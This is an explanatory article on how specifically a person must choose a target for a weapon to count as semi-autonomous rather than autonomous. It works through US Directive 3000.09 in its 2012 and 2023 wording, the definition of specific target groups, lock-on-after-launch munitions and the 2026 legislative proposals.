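# How specific a human's choice of target must be to count as human selection

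## What it means for a person to select a target

The most widely used definitions describe an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 but still haven't agreed on a definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Much of the difficulty is in deciding what "selects" means. Almost every weapon with a sensor leaves something to the machine, and almost every weapon, autonomous or not, is used because somebody ordered it. Whether the person or the machine selected the target therefore depends on how much the person's order had already specified.

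### One order at four levels

A naval officer with a missile that can use its own radar to find ships can give the order to attack at four levels of detail.

With the order "Attack that ship," the officer singles out an individual target, meaning one particular object (on land it might be a person). The officer has had the chance to consider whether the ship is a warship, whether it is worth a missile, and who else is nearby. The missile then only has to fly there, find the ship again if it has moved, and steer into it.

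An officer who orders "Attack those four ships" has chosen a group of targets and judged all four to be fair targets. The missiles' software may determine which missile goes to which ship and, if there are only two missiles, which two ships are not attacked. US policy calls a bounded set like this a "specific target group" and treats it much like an individual target.

The order "Attack any destroyer of this type" specifies a target class rather than a particular ship. The officer has decided what sort of thing the missile may hit, but may not know how many such ships are nearby, where they are or what they are doing. The machine has to determine whether each object it senses fits the description. The officer might have spared a destroyer lying next to a hospital ship, but the description still covers that destroyer unless someone anticipated the situation and wrote in an exception.

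The order "Attack any warship in this box" specifies a place. Militaries sometimes call the box a kill box, but the plainer term is search area, the bounded space within which a weapon may look for targets. The target description is now looser, since it covers any warship, and much of the limit on what can be hit comes from the border. The officer has decided where the attack may happen and usually for how long, since the weapon will run out of fuel, but the weapon selects which ships inside the border to hit.

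Suppose another destroyer of the same type arrives after launch. If the order was "that ship" or "those four ships," nobody has chosen the new ship, and a missile that hits it has hit the wrong target. If the order was "any destroyer of this type," or "any warship in this box" and the new ship has entered the box, hitting it is what the officer ordered.

Orders that specify a class of target and orders that specify an area overlap. Every weapon has a limited range, so an order to attack a class always covers some area. An order to attack within an area also needs a description of the target, or the missile would also attack fishing boats. The officer can narrow either the class or the area. Specifying a box two kilometers wide that is expected to hold only one warship for the next ten minutes comes close to selecting that ship, but it is not the same, because another warship could sail in.

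A targeted group can also scatter while the weapon is on its way. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 Just Security article, describes a scenario in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is uncertain whether the drones should then be free to hunt for single tanks nearby. Unless they can tell the original tanks from others of the same model, the target has changed from a specific group to a class of tanks within an area, even though nobody gave a new order.

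US policy distinguishes between selecting four particular ships and specifying any destroyer of a given type. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. Autonomous weapons, apart from certain defensive and non-lethal ones, must pass a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. Weapons that are only ever semi-autonomous do not need this review. Whether a treaty on autonomous weapons covered a given missile would likewise depend on where its drafters drew the line.

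### The steps of an attack and the two senses of "select"

In an attack, someone or something has to detect an object, identify it, select it for attack and then engage it, which is the military term for using force against it. Armed forces divide the sequence into more steps. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) gives the usual version as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, where "fix" means determining the target's position and "assess" means checking the result. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) adds such tasks as cueing (drawing an operator's attention to a possible target), ranking targets, timing the shot and detonating the warhead.

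Machines have done many of these jobs for decades. A radar detects an aircraft, software suggests what kind it is, and a computer may time the shot. Under US policy, a weapon can use machines for nearly every step and still count as semi-autonomous, as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select. The classification therefore depends heavily on that decision, but "select" can mean two different acts.

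Selecting a target involves two acts, deciding to attack something and picking out, from all the physical objects present, the one that fits the decision. A soldier who aims a rifle at someone does both at once, so there is no need to tell them apart, but homing munitions separate them.

A homing munition is a missile, torpedo or bomb that steers itself to a target it senses. A bomb guided to satellite coordinates is not a homing munition, because it will hit the spot whether or not the target is still there. A homing munition's seeker consists of a sensor and a processor that find the target and follow it. Some seekers detect noise, heat or radio signals that the target gives off, while others send out radar pulses and detect the echo. To tell a ship from the sea around it, the processor compares the sensor's input with a signature, the pattern typical of that kind of object. A target library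 is a stored collection of signatures.

A seeker may be able to recognize only a class of object. Scharre and Horowitz treated a weapon that could recognize a specific tank or ship by its unique signature as a future possibility. In many ordinary attacks, the officer intends to hit a particular ship, but the seeker matches a description that other ships might also fit.

The gap between what a person chooses to attack and what the weapon homes in on is as old as homing weapons. One of the first was the *Zaunkönig* (Wren), a German torpedo of the Second World War. A submarine crew would find an enemy ship and fire at it. The torpedo ran straight for 400 meters, then two underwater microphones switched on and it turned toward the noise of the ship's propeller. The crew had decided to sink a particular ship, but from that point the sound reaching the microphones determined which ship the torpedo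 hit. If a second ship crossed its path, the torpedo had no record of which one the crew had chosen.

Either sense of "select", taken alone, makes the term "autonomous weapon" useless. If selecting means picking out the physical object, homing weapons have been autonomous since the 1940s. If it means deciding to attack something, hardly any weapon is autonomous, because even an officer who sends a missile after "any destroyer of this type" has decided to attack something.

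Some critics had argued that a seeker already selects targets. Scharre and Horowitz replied that, if so, autonomous weapons would have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and the debate would be pointless. To exclude this reading, they proposed a definition that depends on whether a human has decided to engage "those specific targets." The definition still treats selecting as deciding, but requires the decision to be about specific targets. It also reserves the word "decision" for people, which avoids an argument about whether machines have free will.

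The definition is useful, but this argument for it is weak. It assumes that autonomous weapons mostly do not exist yet, and then favors the reading that keeps this true. Scharre had helped to shape the US policy while working at the Pentagon. Anyone who thinks that some existing missiles already leave too much to the seeker has no reason to accept that assumption. Their point about how weapons are used is much better. The Wren could not roam the ocean looking for ships, so firing it before finding one would have wasted a torpedo. A ship sank far more because the crew chose it than because of anything the microphones did. A weapon that can search for hours breaks this link between the crew's choice and the ship that sinks, even if its seeker is no more sophisticated.

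The official US wording does not resolve the ambiguity. The Department of Defense defines target selection as the "identification" of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement, but it also lists "identifying potential targets" among the tasks a machine may perform in a semi-autonomous weapon. The two can be reconciled, since recognizing what an object is differs from designating it for attack, but the Department leaves readers to draw that distinction themselves.

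Selection can also happen away from the weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software which merges sensor feeds and assigns targets to drones can select targets just as a drone can. They want the US definition of an autonomous weapon to cover such software too.

In Ekelhof's account, target selection starts even earlier, with the people who plan a campaign. It runs through several phases and need not involve a weapon. In a NATO operation, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves broad target sets such as air defenses or military supplies. Military staffs then analyze how the enemy's systems fit together, which can take many months. They check the intelligence behind each proposed target and whether an attack would be lawful. A commander approves a prioritized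 list, and only then does a unit receive the job of striking the targets on it.

Applied to the naval officer's four orders, Ekelhof's account means that people in a single campaign choose targets first by class and later by particular object. The pilot may be carrying out a selection that somebody else made weeks before. Choosing targets by class is normal, since political leaders do it at the start of every such operation. Ordering a missile to strike "any destroyer of this type" is different because no person narrows the class down before the missile strikes. Ekelhof's account covers planned attacks but not self-defense, where there is no time for an elaborate process.

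### How much the person knows, and whether the person can still step in

A person can select a specific target while knowing little about it. Scharre, in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, describes air combat beyond visual range. A computer picks out possible targets, typically from radar data, and passes them to the pilot, who has neither a direct view nor a picture of the other aircraft. The pilot considers its altitude and speed, the signals from an electronic system that tells friend from foe, and the general situation, then decides to attack that particular aircraft and fires. The decision rests on a handful of readings. If they are misleading and the aircraft is an airliner, the pilot has still selected it as the target.

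Suppose, conversely, that a commander has watched a stretch of sea for a week and knows that only enemy warships use it. An order to attack any ship there would be vague, but the commander might have better grounds for it than the pilot had. Surroundings matter a great deal, and Scharre and Horowitz point out that some, such as the undersea environment, are less cluttered and hold fewer civilians. Still, the commander's knowledge is general. Nobody can weigh facts about a particular ship, such as a white flag or a crew taking to the lifeboats, before somebody has singled that ship out.

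Whether a person can intervene after the weapon is activated is a separate question from how specifically they chose the target. Aegis, a US defensive system on ships, and Patriot, a missile defense system on land, both have wartime modes in which they fire at any incoming threat that meets set parameters, without an operator approving each shot. Operators watch the system and can shut it down, so the choice of target is unspecific but supervised. However, they may not realize that the system is malfunctioning until it has fired at something it should not have, so this supervision is better at preventing further mistakes than the first one.

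With a "fire and forget" missile, a person chooses the exact target, but nobody can call the missile back after launch. Some other weapons let people choose the target and also change it after launch. For example, the Block IV Tomahawk, a US cruise missile, has a radio link through which people can redirect it to a different target in flight.

The popular phrases "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" blur the difference between choosing a target and being able to stop an attack. Scharre and Horowitz class the fire-and-forget missile as having a human in the loop, because a person chose its target, and Aegis in its automatic mode as having a human on the loop, because a person can only monitor and halt it. "In the loop" is the stronger form of control, as many people assume, only when the target is being chosen. After launch, the missile's operator can do nothing, while the Aegis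 crew can still switch their system off.

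## The US rule on specific target groups, 2012 to 2026

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another update, due in early September. No new text had appeared by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public guide to how specific an operator's choice of target must be for a weapon to count as semi-autonomous.

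Both versions reserve the semi-autonomous category for weapons meant to engage only what an operator has selected. They differ in how they define selection, whether they explain what a specific target group is, and what they require of an armed drone that loses contact with its operator.

### The wording in 2012 and 2023

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | The "determination" that a target or specific group of targets "is to be engaged" | The "identification" of a target or specific group of targets "for engagement" |
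| Specific target group | The term appears without a definition | A discrete group, such as one particular formation of tanks; a class or type does not qualify |
| Who selects | A "human operator" | An "operator" |
| Semi-autonomous armed drone that loses contact | Its design must keep it from selecting and engaging new targets | No specific rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
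| Weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes | No specific rule | Needs senior review unless an exemption applies |

Dropping the word "human" made no difference, because both texts define an operator as a person. The change to the definition of "target selection" causes more difficulty. In 2012 the Department of Defense distinguished identifying a potential target, which a machine could do, from selecting one, which meant determining that it was to be engaged. Since 2023 "identification" has covered both. Suppose software marks a vehicle as a tank and puts it forward for attack, and an officer then approves the strike. The officer clearly made the selection under the 2012 wording, but under the 2023 wording someone could argue that the software had already made it.

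The Pentagon probably didn't intend that result. The 2023 text still requires the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon to keep control of "the decision to select" targets, which only makes sense if selecting is something one decides to do. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the old version, reviewed the new one paragraph by paragraph in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He found the substance of the semi-autonomous category unchanged and did not comment on the new definition of selection. That definition is less clear than the old one, although Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the revision, told reporters that one aim was to clarify the language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand it the same way (Breaking Defense, *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*, 2023).

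In both versions of the Pentagon's directive, a machine or a person can select a target. The 2012 directive applied to guided munitions that can "independently select and discriminate targets," and the 2023 directive applies to those capable of "automated target selection." The weapon's category depends on whether an operator has selected the target first.

### What counts as a specific target group

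For ten years the rule depended on the term "specific target group", which had no official definition. "Specific" could mean a specific type. In that case, an order to attack all tanks of one model would name a specific target group, and a weapon that roamed looking for those tanks would be semi-autonomous. Scharre wrote that the term had caused considerable confusion. He considered the new definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 directive because it directly affects what counts as an autonomous weapon.

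The Department of Defense now defines a specific target group as a "discrete group of potential targets." It gives three examples, each with the word "particular" in front: a flight of enemy aircraft (a few aircraft flying together as a unit), a tank formation and a flotilla of ships. The definition excludes a general class of targets and a specific type of target, such as one model of tank or aircraft.

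In all three examples, the members already exist as a group when the operator chooses them. They are in roughly the same place, and an observer could in principle count them. A class has no fixed membership, so a destroyer that arrived late could become a target under the naval officer's order to attack any destroyer of its type. This suggests a test that is not in the directive. The operator has chosen a class if a tank that was elsewhere when the order was given can become a target just by arriving and matching the description.

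The word "potential" also means that an operator who selects a flotilla doesn't have to decide which of its ships will be hit. A missile can still be semi-autonomous if its software makes that decision. Under US policy, it is therefore enough for a person to have chosen the bounded group that contains the object a weapon destroys, rather than the particular object.

Four aircraft flying wingtip to wingtip clearly qualify as a specific target group, but the definition sets no limit on the number of members, the distance between them, or how much the operator must know about each one. Noah Tan, who wrote the Just Security article on the Pentagon's definitions, infers from the repeated word "particular" that categories such as "any armored vehicle" or "any hostile soldier" would be too broad. That seems right, but it doesn't settle the wide range of cases between those categories and four aircraft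 in formation.

The definition also does not mention areas. An operator might order an attack on "every tank in that valley" after counting eight tanks there and confirming that the only road in is blocked. Those eight tanks are arguably a discrete group, described by its location. Without the count and the blocked road, the same words describe a class of target within a given area.

Another part of the 2023 text makes it hard to count a geographic boundary alone as target selection. The Pentagon requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. The 2012 version limited only the time frame. Scharre takes the new paragraph to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography. If autonomous weapons must also have a search area,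 having one cannot make a weapon semi-autonomous.

### Weapons that fit both definitions

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by its capability, as one that "can select and engage targets" without further intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon by its intended use, as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. The directive does not make these categories mutually exclusive, so a weapon can belong to both if it can do more than its users plan to have it do.

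The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril, may be examples. Tan writes in Just Security that they can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group, and that by some measures they are autonomous weapons. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that when an Altius finds a potential target, an operator must decide whether to engage or abort. The drone's classification depends on what enforces that step. If the drone physically cannot attack without the operator's approval, it cannot select and engage targets by itself, so it is only semi-autonomous. If the step is a software setting or a rule in the manual, the drone can select and engage targets by itself but its users intend an operator to decide, so it meets the definitions of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Tan attributes the restriction to a mixture of system design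 and standard procedure.

It makes sense to consider intentions because a test based purely on ability would class many older homing missiles as autonomous. The Pentagon classes some of these missiles as semi-autonomous because of how crews use them. But two identical drones can then fall into different categories, and an outsider inspecting them could not tell which was which. Another drawback is that changing a procedure is much quicker than redesigning a weapon.

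The 2023 revision dealt with part of the overlap. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes now needs senior review, unless it qualifies for one of the defensive or non-lethal exemptions. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously. Because this wording also depends on intention, an autonomous ability that nobody plans to use does not trigger a review, and a weapon that meets both definitions is classified by its intended use.

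The Department of Defense does require some evidence of that intention. Its acquisition rules are supposed to make officials document why a weapon doesn't need senior review, before formal development and again before fielding. According to Scharre, this adds a box that someone has to check during procurement. Commanders of US operations also need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. A commander who let a semi-autonomous drone hunt for targets on its own without that approval would violate the directive, even if the drone's hardware and software were unchanged.

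### What the classification decides

The 2023 directive includes a flow chart for working out whether a weapon needs senior review. It applies whenever somebody proposes a new or modified weapon for formal development or for fielding. A weapon skips the review if any of the following is true:

- An earlier senior approval already covers it, or its only intended use is semi-autonomous.
- It defends crewed platforms or staffed installations against sudden or massed attacks, under an operator's supervision, and targets only equipment.
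- It defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again under supervision and only against equipment.
- It uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

Every other weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment, that the weapon will stay within its limits of time and area, and that its method of choosing targets accounts for the risk to anything that isn't a target. The weapon needs a new approval if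 its algorithms, intended targets or operating environment later change substantially.

An army can therefore buy a missile that will attack "that tank formation" through ordinary procurement, but one that will attack "any tank of that model" needs two rounds of approval from the three officials. This is a significant hurdle, but the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons must also undergo testing and legal review and allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Pentagon has never defined that phrase precisely. As Tan recounts in Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances.

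The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. In 2012, all three reviewing officials had to request the waiver, and it could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version replaced "and" with "or," which Scharre reads as allowing any one of them to ask. It also dropped the exception for legal review from the waiver clause, although the military services still have a separate duty to carry out such reviews.

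Past review decisions would be the best guide to how large or loose a specific target group can be, but the Pentagon does not disclose them. When reporters asked in 2023 which weapons had gone through the process, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular system, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The revised directive set up a working group that can advise a military service on whether a given weapon needs review. If the Pentagon has a working answer for borderline groups, it probably developed there.

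### Drones that lose contact with their operator

The 2012 directive had a special rule for semi-autonomous weapons carried by or built into uncrewed platforms. The Department of Defense required these weapons to be designed so that, if communications failed or deteriorated, they could not select and engage anything an authorized operator had not already selected. A drone on its way to a particular radar truck could still hit the truck after losing its radio link. If the truck had gone, the drone could not look for another one.

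The Pentagon dropped that rule from the 2023 text without giving a reason there, and Scharre's annotations don't mention the removal. The closest surviving provision is the paragraph on time and area, which requires a weapon that can't finish an engagement within the intended limits to break off or get further input from an operator. This is broader than the old rule in that it covers every weapon under the directive, whether or not it has lost contact. But it mainly concerns when and where a weapon may attack. A drone that lost its link and found a different truck five minutes later and one kilometer away might still be within the time and area limits.

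The deletion changes little for a drone that is meant to search for new targets once its link fails. Such a drone would have needed senior review under the 2012 directive and still needs it now, because it has a mode in which people intend it to function autonomously. The change affects drones that can do this but are not meant to, because their designers had to rule the behavior out in 2012, and now it appears to be enough that nobody intends it. The old rule was a rare case in which the semi-autonomous category depended on what a weapon would actually do after losing contact with its operator. Enemy jamming makes loss of contact common, and both versions of the directive list jamming among the causes of weapon failure.

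### When a tank formation scatters

A group can meet the definition when the operator selects it but disperse before the weapon arrives. This happens in the Just Security scenario, where a brigade sends a drone swarm after a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. At the time of the order, the formation matches one of the Pentagon's own examples almost word for word.

Suppose the tanks can travel 30 kilometers an hour across country, and the swarm arrives 20 minutes after the reconnaissance aircraft sees them. If they split up as soon as they are seen, each could be up to 10 kilometers away when the swarm arrives, somewhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometers. If they split up only five minutes before the swarm arrives, each will be somewhere in a circle of about 20 square kilometers around the point where they separated. Other tanks of the same model might be in either circle, but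 the larger one has much more room for them.

Whether the group still exists depends partly on whether the operator selected the tanks or their formation, which ceased to exist when they drove apart. It makes more sense to say that the operator selected the tanks. The brigade wanted to destroy those vehicles, and it would be odd if a driver could cancel the selection by pulling off the road. On this view the tanks remain selected wherever they go, and the difficulty is recognizing them.

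If a surveillance drone has followed every tank since the first sighting, it can pass their positions to the swarm, and each tank can still be traced to the operator's choice, however far apart they are. If nobody has followed the tanks, but reconnaissance has covered the whole district and found no others, the swarm can search by type and will probably hit the right ones. The link to the operator's choice is then only as reliable as the operator's knowledge of the area. If nobody has followed the tanks and others may be in the area, the swarm can only attack tanks of that model within the search area, so the operator's order has become an order against a class.

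The important moment is therefore when the tanks can be told apart from others only by their type and rough location. Scattering makes this more likely, but it can also happen without scattering. A formation could stay in order on a road through a forest and still come out mixed up with a second column, and the swarm would then have lost track of the selected group.

Tracking the tanks also doesn't keep the operator's judgment up to date. The brigade may have approved an attack on a column in open country with nobody else around, and one of those tanks may now be parked beside a farmhouse. The operator selected that tank but never considered whether to attack it there. Tan says that letting the swarm hunt for single tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice, even if the swarm stays within its assigned area. If the swarm then violated the law of war,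 it is unclear whether the commander who approved the formation as a target would be responsible.

The directive partly answers this by requiring a weapon that cannot complete its engagement as intended to stop or go back to an operator. But that depends on what the commander intended. A commander could have said at the start, "Attack this formation, and if it breaks up, attack any tanks within five kilometers." A swarm that kept looking for tanks would then be following orders while selecting its own targets.

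Because the categories depend on intended use, the Pentagon would have to decide before the battle what the drones will do if they arrive and find no formation, and classify the swarm accordingly. If they are meant to search for single tanks by type, they have an autonomous mode and need senior review. If they are meant to break off, call an operator or attack only tanks that have been tracked continuously, they can remain semi-autonomous.

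A brigade commander might object that this lets enemy tanks escape by driving in different directions, especially if jamming prevents the drones from contacting the operator. Any enemy tank nearby may be a lawful target, whichever formation it came from. This is a reasonable argument for giving the swarm an autonomous mode and getting it approved, but it doesn't show that the operator selected tanks nobody had seen. Tan wants the Pentagon to expand its definition of a specific target group to deal with such cases. A rule on how old a sighting may be, or on when a weapon must have tracked the members of a group continuously, would resolve many of them.

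### The overdue update and the defense bill

Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on June 5. The memorandum gave the secretary of war, the administration's title for the secretary of defense, 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive, and it required a review every year after that. CSIS describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, though the 2012 version required the Pentagon to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current within five years.

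The memorandum gives little detail about what the update should change. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, in line with a broader policy of adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers to its deployment. It does not mention target selection or the definition of a specific target group. The Pentagon could keep, tighten or loosen those definitions and still comply.

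On August 13, three weeks before the deadline, *DoW Directives*, the Department of War's official list, still gave January 25, 2023 as the date of Directive 3000.09. In early December, three months after the deadline, there was still no public sign of a new text. The Pentagon may have missed the date, or it may have issued a revision without releasing it. Both earlier versions were public, but the memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues.

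Some in Congress worried about a quick rewrite. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon in June to ask how the new directive would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from hitting US troops. Gallego (2026) argued that the 90-day deadline raised serious questions about whether anyone had analyzed the risks properly. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, was less concerned about the update and trusted the military to want reliable weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but he thought Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law.

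The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, and it sets out a procedure for approving weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A defense official incorrectly told the same outlet that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

Congress may put parts of the policy into law through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defense policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on June 10. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the bill would codify the existing senior review. The Pentagon could then no longer abolish the review by rewriting its own directive, and the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons would matter under the law. The bill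 would also require systems to record the data and logic they use to select targets. In the scattered tanks example, these records could help investigators determine whether the swarm hit the vehicles the brigade chose or others of the same model.

The committee's text would forbid the use of AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment," according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). That would turn a vague Pentagon phrase into a legal standard. Liang notes that the bill tries to clarify the phrase by listing features such as supervision, a way to stop the weapon and fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control. Those features concern what people can do after activation, and no published account of the bill describes a rule on how narrowly an operator must specify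 a target beforehand.

A separate Senate bill, S. 4697, does address that point, although it mostly repeats the Pentagon's formula. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups "previously selected by a human operator." The bill restores "human" from the 2012 wording and adds "previously," which makes it harder to argue that an operator selects a target by letting the weapon find one.

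The House Armed Services Committee's version would leave more to the Pentagon. It would have the department revise the directive to cover AI that helps with operational planning, target development and recommendations to engage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change," because the Pentagon would need rules for software that helps decide what to attack as well as for the weapons that attack it. Liang considered final passage of the Senate's provisions uncertain. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the authorization act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784.

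## Homing munitions launched before they have found their target

The US rule on selection is easiest to apply when a weapon has found its target before launch. But crews fire many missiles and torpedoes at ships or aircraft that the seekers cannot yet detect, and the seekers switch on seconds or minutes later. The operator has chosen one object, but the seeker will home in on anything that fits its target description. The Pentagon still counts such weapons as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use them in a way that makes the chosen object the only one the seeker is likely to find.

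### Locking on before and after launch

A seeker locks on when it picks out one of the objects it detects and starts to follow it. With lock-on before launch, this happens while the weapon is still on its aircraft or launcher, so a person can check the object and hold fire if it is the wrong one. A pilot with a heat-seeking missile hears a tone when the seeker has found a source of heat. A soldier with a Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, frames a tank in an infrared picture and fires once the missile is following it. The missile might still lose its lock in flight and find something else, for instance if an aircraft releases flares, but at the moment of firing a person has checked that the seeker is following the object they want to destroy.

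With lock-on after launch, nobody makes that match before firing. Scharre and Horowitz explain that militaries use this method when the target is too far away for the seeker to detect from the launch point. If the missile skims the waves, a ship 60 kilometers away is also below its horizon.

The main question is whether a person sees what the weapon is about to hit while there is still time to act, and the moment of launch is only a rough guide to that. According to Just Security, operators largely piloted earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small American attack drone, and had to give up control only for the final dive. The drone's guidance took over well after launch, when the operator had already picked out the target.

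A long-range shot at another aircraft usually offers no such check. In the version that Scharre and Horowitz describe, it goes like this:

1. The pilot decides to attack an aircraft that the fighter's radar has detected.
2. The pilot considers where the aircraft will be when the missile gets close, and what else could be there.
3. The pilot fires. The missile has no data about that particular aircraft and flies toward a point in space.
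4. The seeker switches on and searches the region ahead for anything that meets its parameters.
5. The seeker locks on to an object that fits, and the missile steers into it.

If the missile had locked on before launch, the fighter would have passed it data on the specific target. Because it locks on after launch, the seeker finds the aircraft the pilot chose only if the pilot judged the point and its surroundings correctly.

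A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes the same sequence for a missile that attacks radars. The pilot believes there is an enemy radar at a certain place and fires. After flying some distance, the missile turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. A radar is less likely than an aircraft to have moved during the flight, but its crew may have switched it off. The seeker might then pick up a different radar nearby.

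### The acquisition basket clause

The acquisition basket is the region in which a seeker, once switched on, can detect and lock on to an object. The Department of Defense uses the term without explaining it in its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. That definition includes fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch munitions that rely on tactics, techniques and procedures to "maximize the probability that the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" are ones an operator has selected. The department's 2012 directive had almost the same clause.

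The weapon therefore doesn't need to recognize the particular target. Someone who sends a friend into a room to fetch a chair doesn't need to describe the chair if it is the only one there. In the same way, a person can use a missile that will attack any large ship to attack one particular ship, as long as no other large ship is in the basket.

Whether the missile hits the target the operator chose therefore depends on aim, timing and knowledge of the surroundings. Aim determines where the missile will be when the seeker switches on. Timing determines the size of the basket, because a seeker that switches on close to the target has less space in front of it. If it switches on too late, however, the target may have moved out of its view. Even with good aim and timing, the missile may hit the wrong ship if the operator doesn't know that a second one is sailing a kilometer from the target.

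The clause is about how crews use a weapon, so the seeker alone doesn't determine the weapon's category. Scharre compares an ordinary anti-radar missile with the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches a wide area for radars. Their seekers may work in the same way, but the Harpy stays in the air longer and probably has a wider field of view, and the person who launches it doesn't have a particular radar in mind.

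The clause leaves three things open. First, "maximize" sets no minimum chance of success. A crew in a crowded strait could do everything possible to keep other ships out of the basket and still have a one-in-three chance of failing. Read literally, the clause would cover that shot as well as one in an empty ocean, though a commander would have good reason to forbid the shot in the strait.

The meaning of "targets" is also unclear. It makes more sense for the word to cover anything the seeker might accept. If it covered only things that an operator might want to attack, a fishing boat in the basket wouldn't matter even if the seeker would lock on to it, and that can't be the purpose of the clause. The Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, which would include an attack on the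 fishing boat.

Finally, the clause covers only the moment when the seeker activates. If the seeker locks on within a second or two, other objects have little time to enter the basket. But if it stays on for several minutes while the weapon moves forward, it searches a much larger area, and the clause has no rule for objects the seeker detects along the way.

### How far a ship can move while the missile is in the air

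Some simple arithmetic shows how much work the tactics have to do. The numbers here are an illustration and don't describe any particular missile.

Suppose an operator knows exactly where a ship is and fires a missile at it from 60 kilometers away. The missile flies at 250 meters per second, so it takes 240 seconds to arrive. The ship can move at 15 meters per second (about 29 knots) in any direction, so by then it could be anywhere within 3.6 kilometers of where it was, an area of about 41 square kilometers.

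If the positions of other ships are random and independent, with an average of *d* ships per square kilometer, the chance that at least one of them is in an area *A* is

1 − e^(−*dA*)

The product *dA* is the average number of other ships in the area, and e^(−*dA*) is the chance that there are none. The chance that at least one other ship is in the area is about 4% at a density of one other ship per 1,000 square kilometers, and about 33% at one per 100 square kilometers.

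The radius of the area where the ship could be grows in proportion to the time since someone last knew its position, so the area grows with the square of that time. The area shrinks if the missile receives a new position during its flight, and it is larger if the sighting was already old at launch.

| Age of the last known position when the missile arrives | Radius | Area | Chance of another ship at 1 per 1,000 km² | Chance at 1 per 100 km² |
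|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.45 km | 0.64 km² | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 60 seconds | 0.9 km | 2.5 km² | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| 240 seconds (no updates) | 3.6 km | 41 km² | 4% | 33% |
| 24 minutes (a sighting 20 minutes old at launch, then no updates) | 21.6 km | 1,466 km² | 77% | Over 99.9% |

An update 30 seconds before arrival cuts the chance of another ship in the busier sea from 33% to less than 1%. A faster missile would also lower the chance. At 750 meters per second, it would need only 80 seconds to arrive, and the area would shrink to a ninth. In the last row, the sighting is as old as in the scattered tanks scenario, and the seeker would probably have to search for the ship. The weapon then starts to resemble the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which could fly a search pattern if it didn't find its target at first.

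Scharre and Horowitz note that some cruise missiles fly for several hours. They add that such long flights are more likely with weapons sent to a fixed location, because a moving target would probably have left by the time the weapon arrived.

The model leaves out a good deal, which can make its estimate too low or too high. Ships follow lanes, gather near ports and sail in formation, so the chance of finding other ships near a warship can be much higher than the average for that sea. But a ship on a known course is unlikely to turn around at full speed the moment someone fires, so the circle is an upper limit on how far it can have gone. The model also assumes that the first position was exact.

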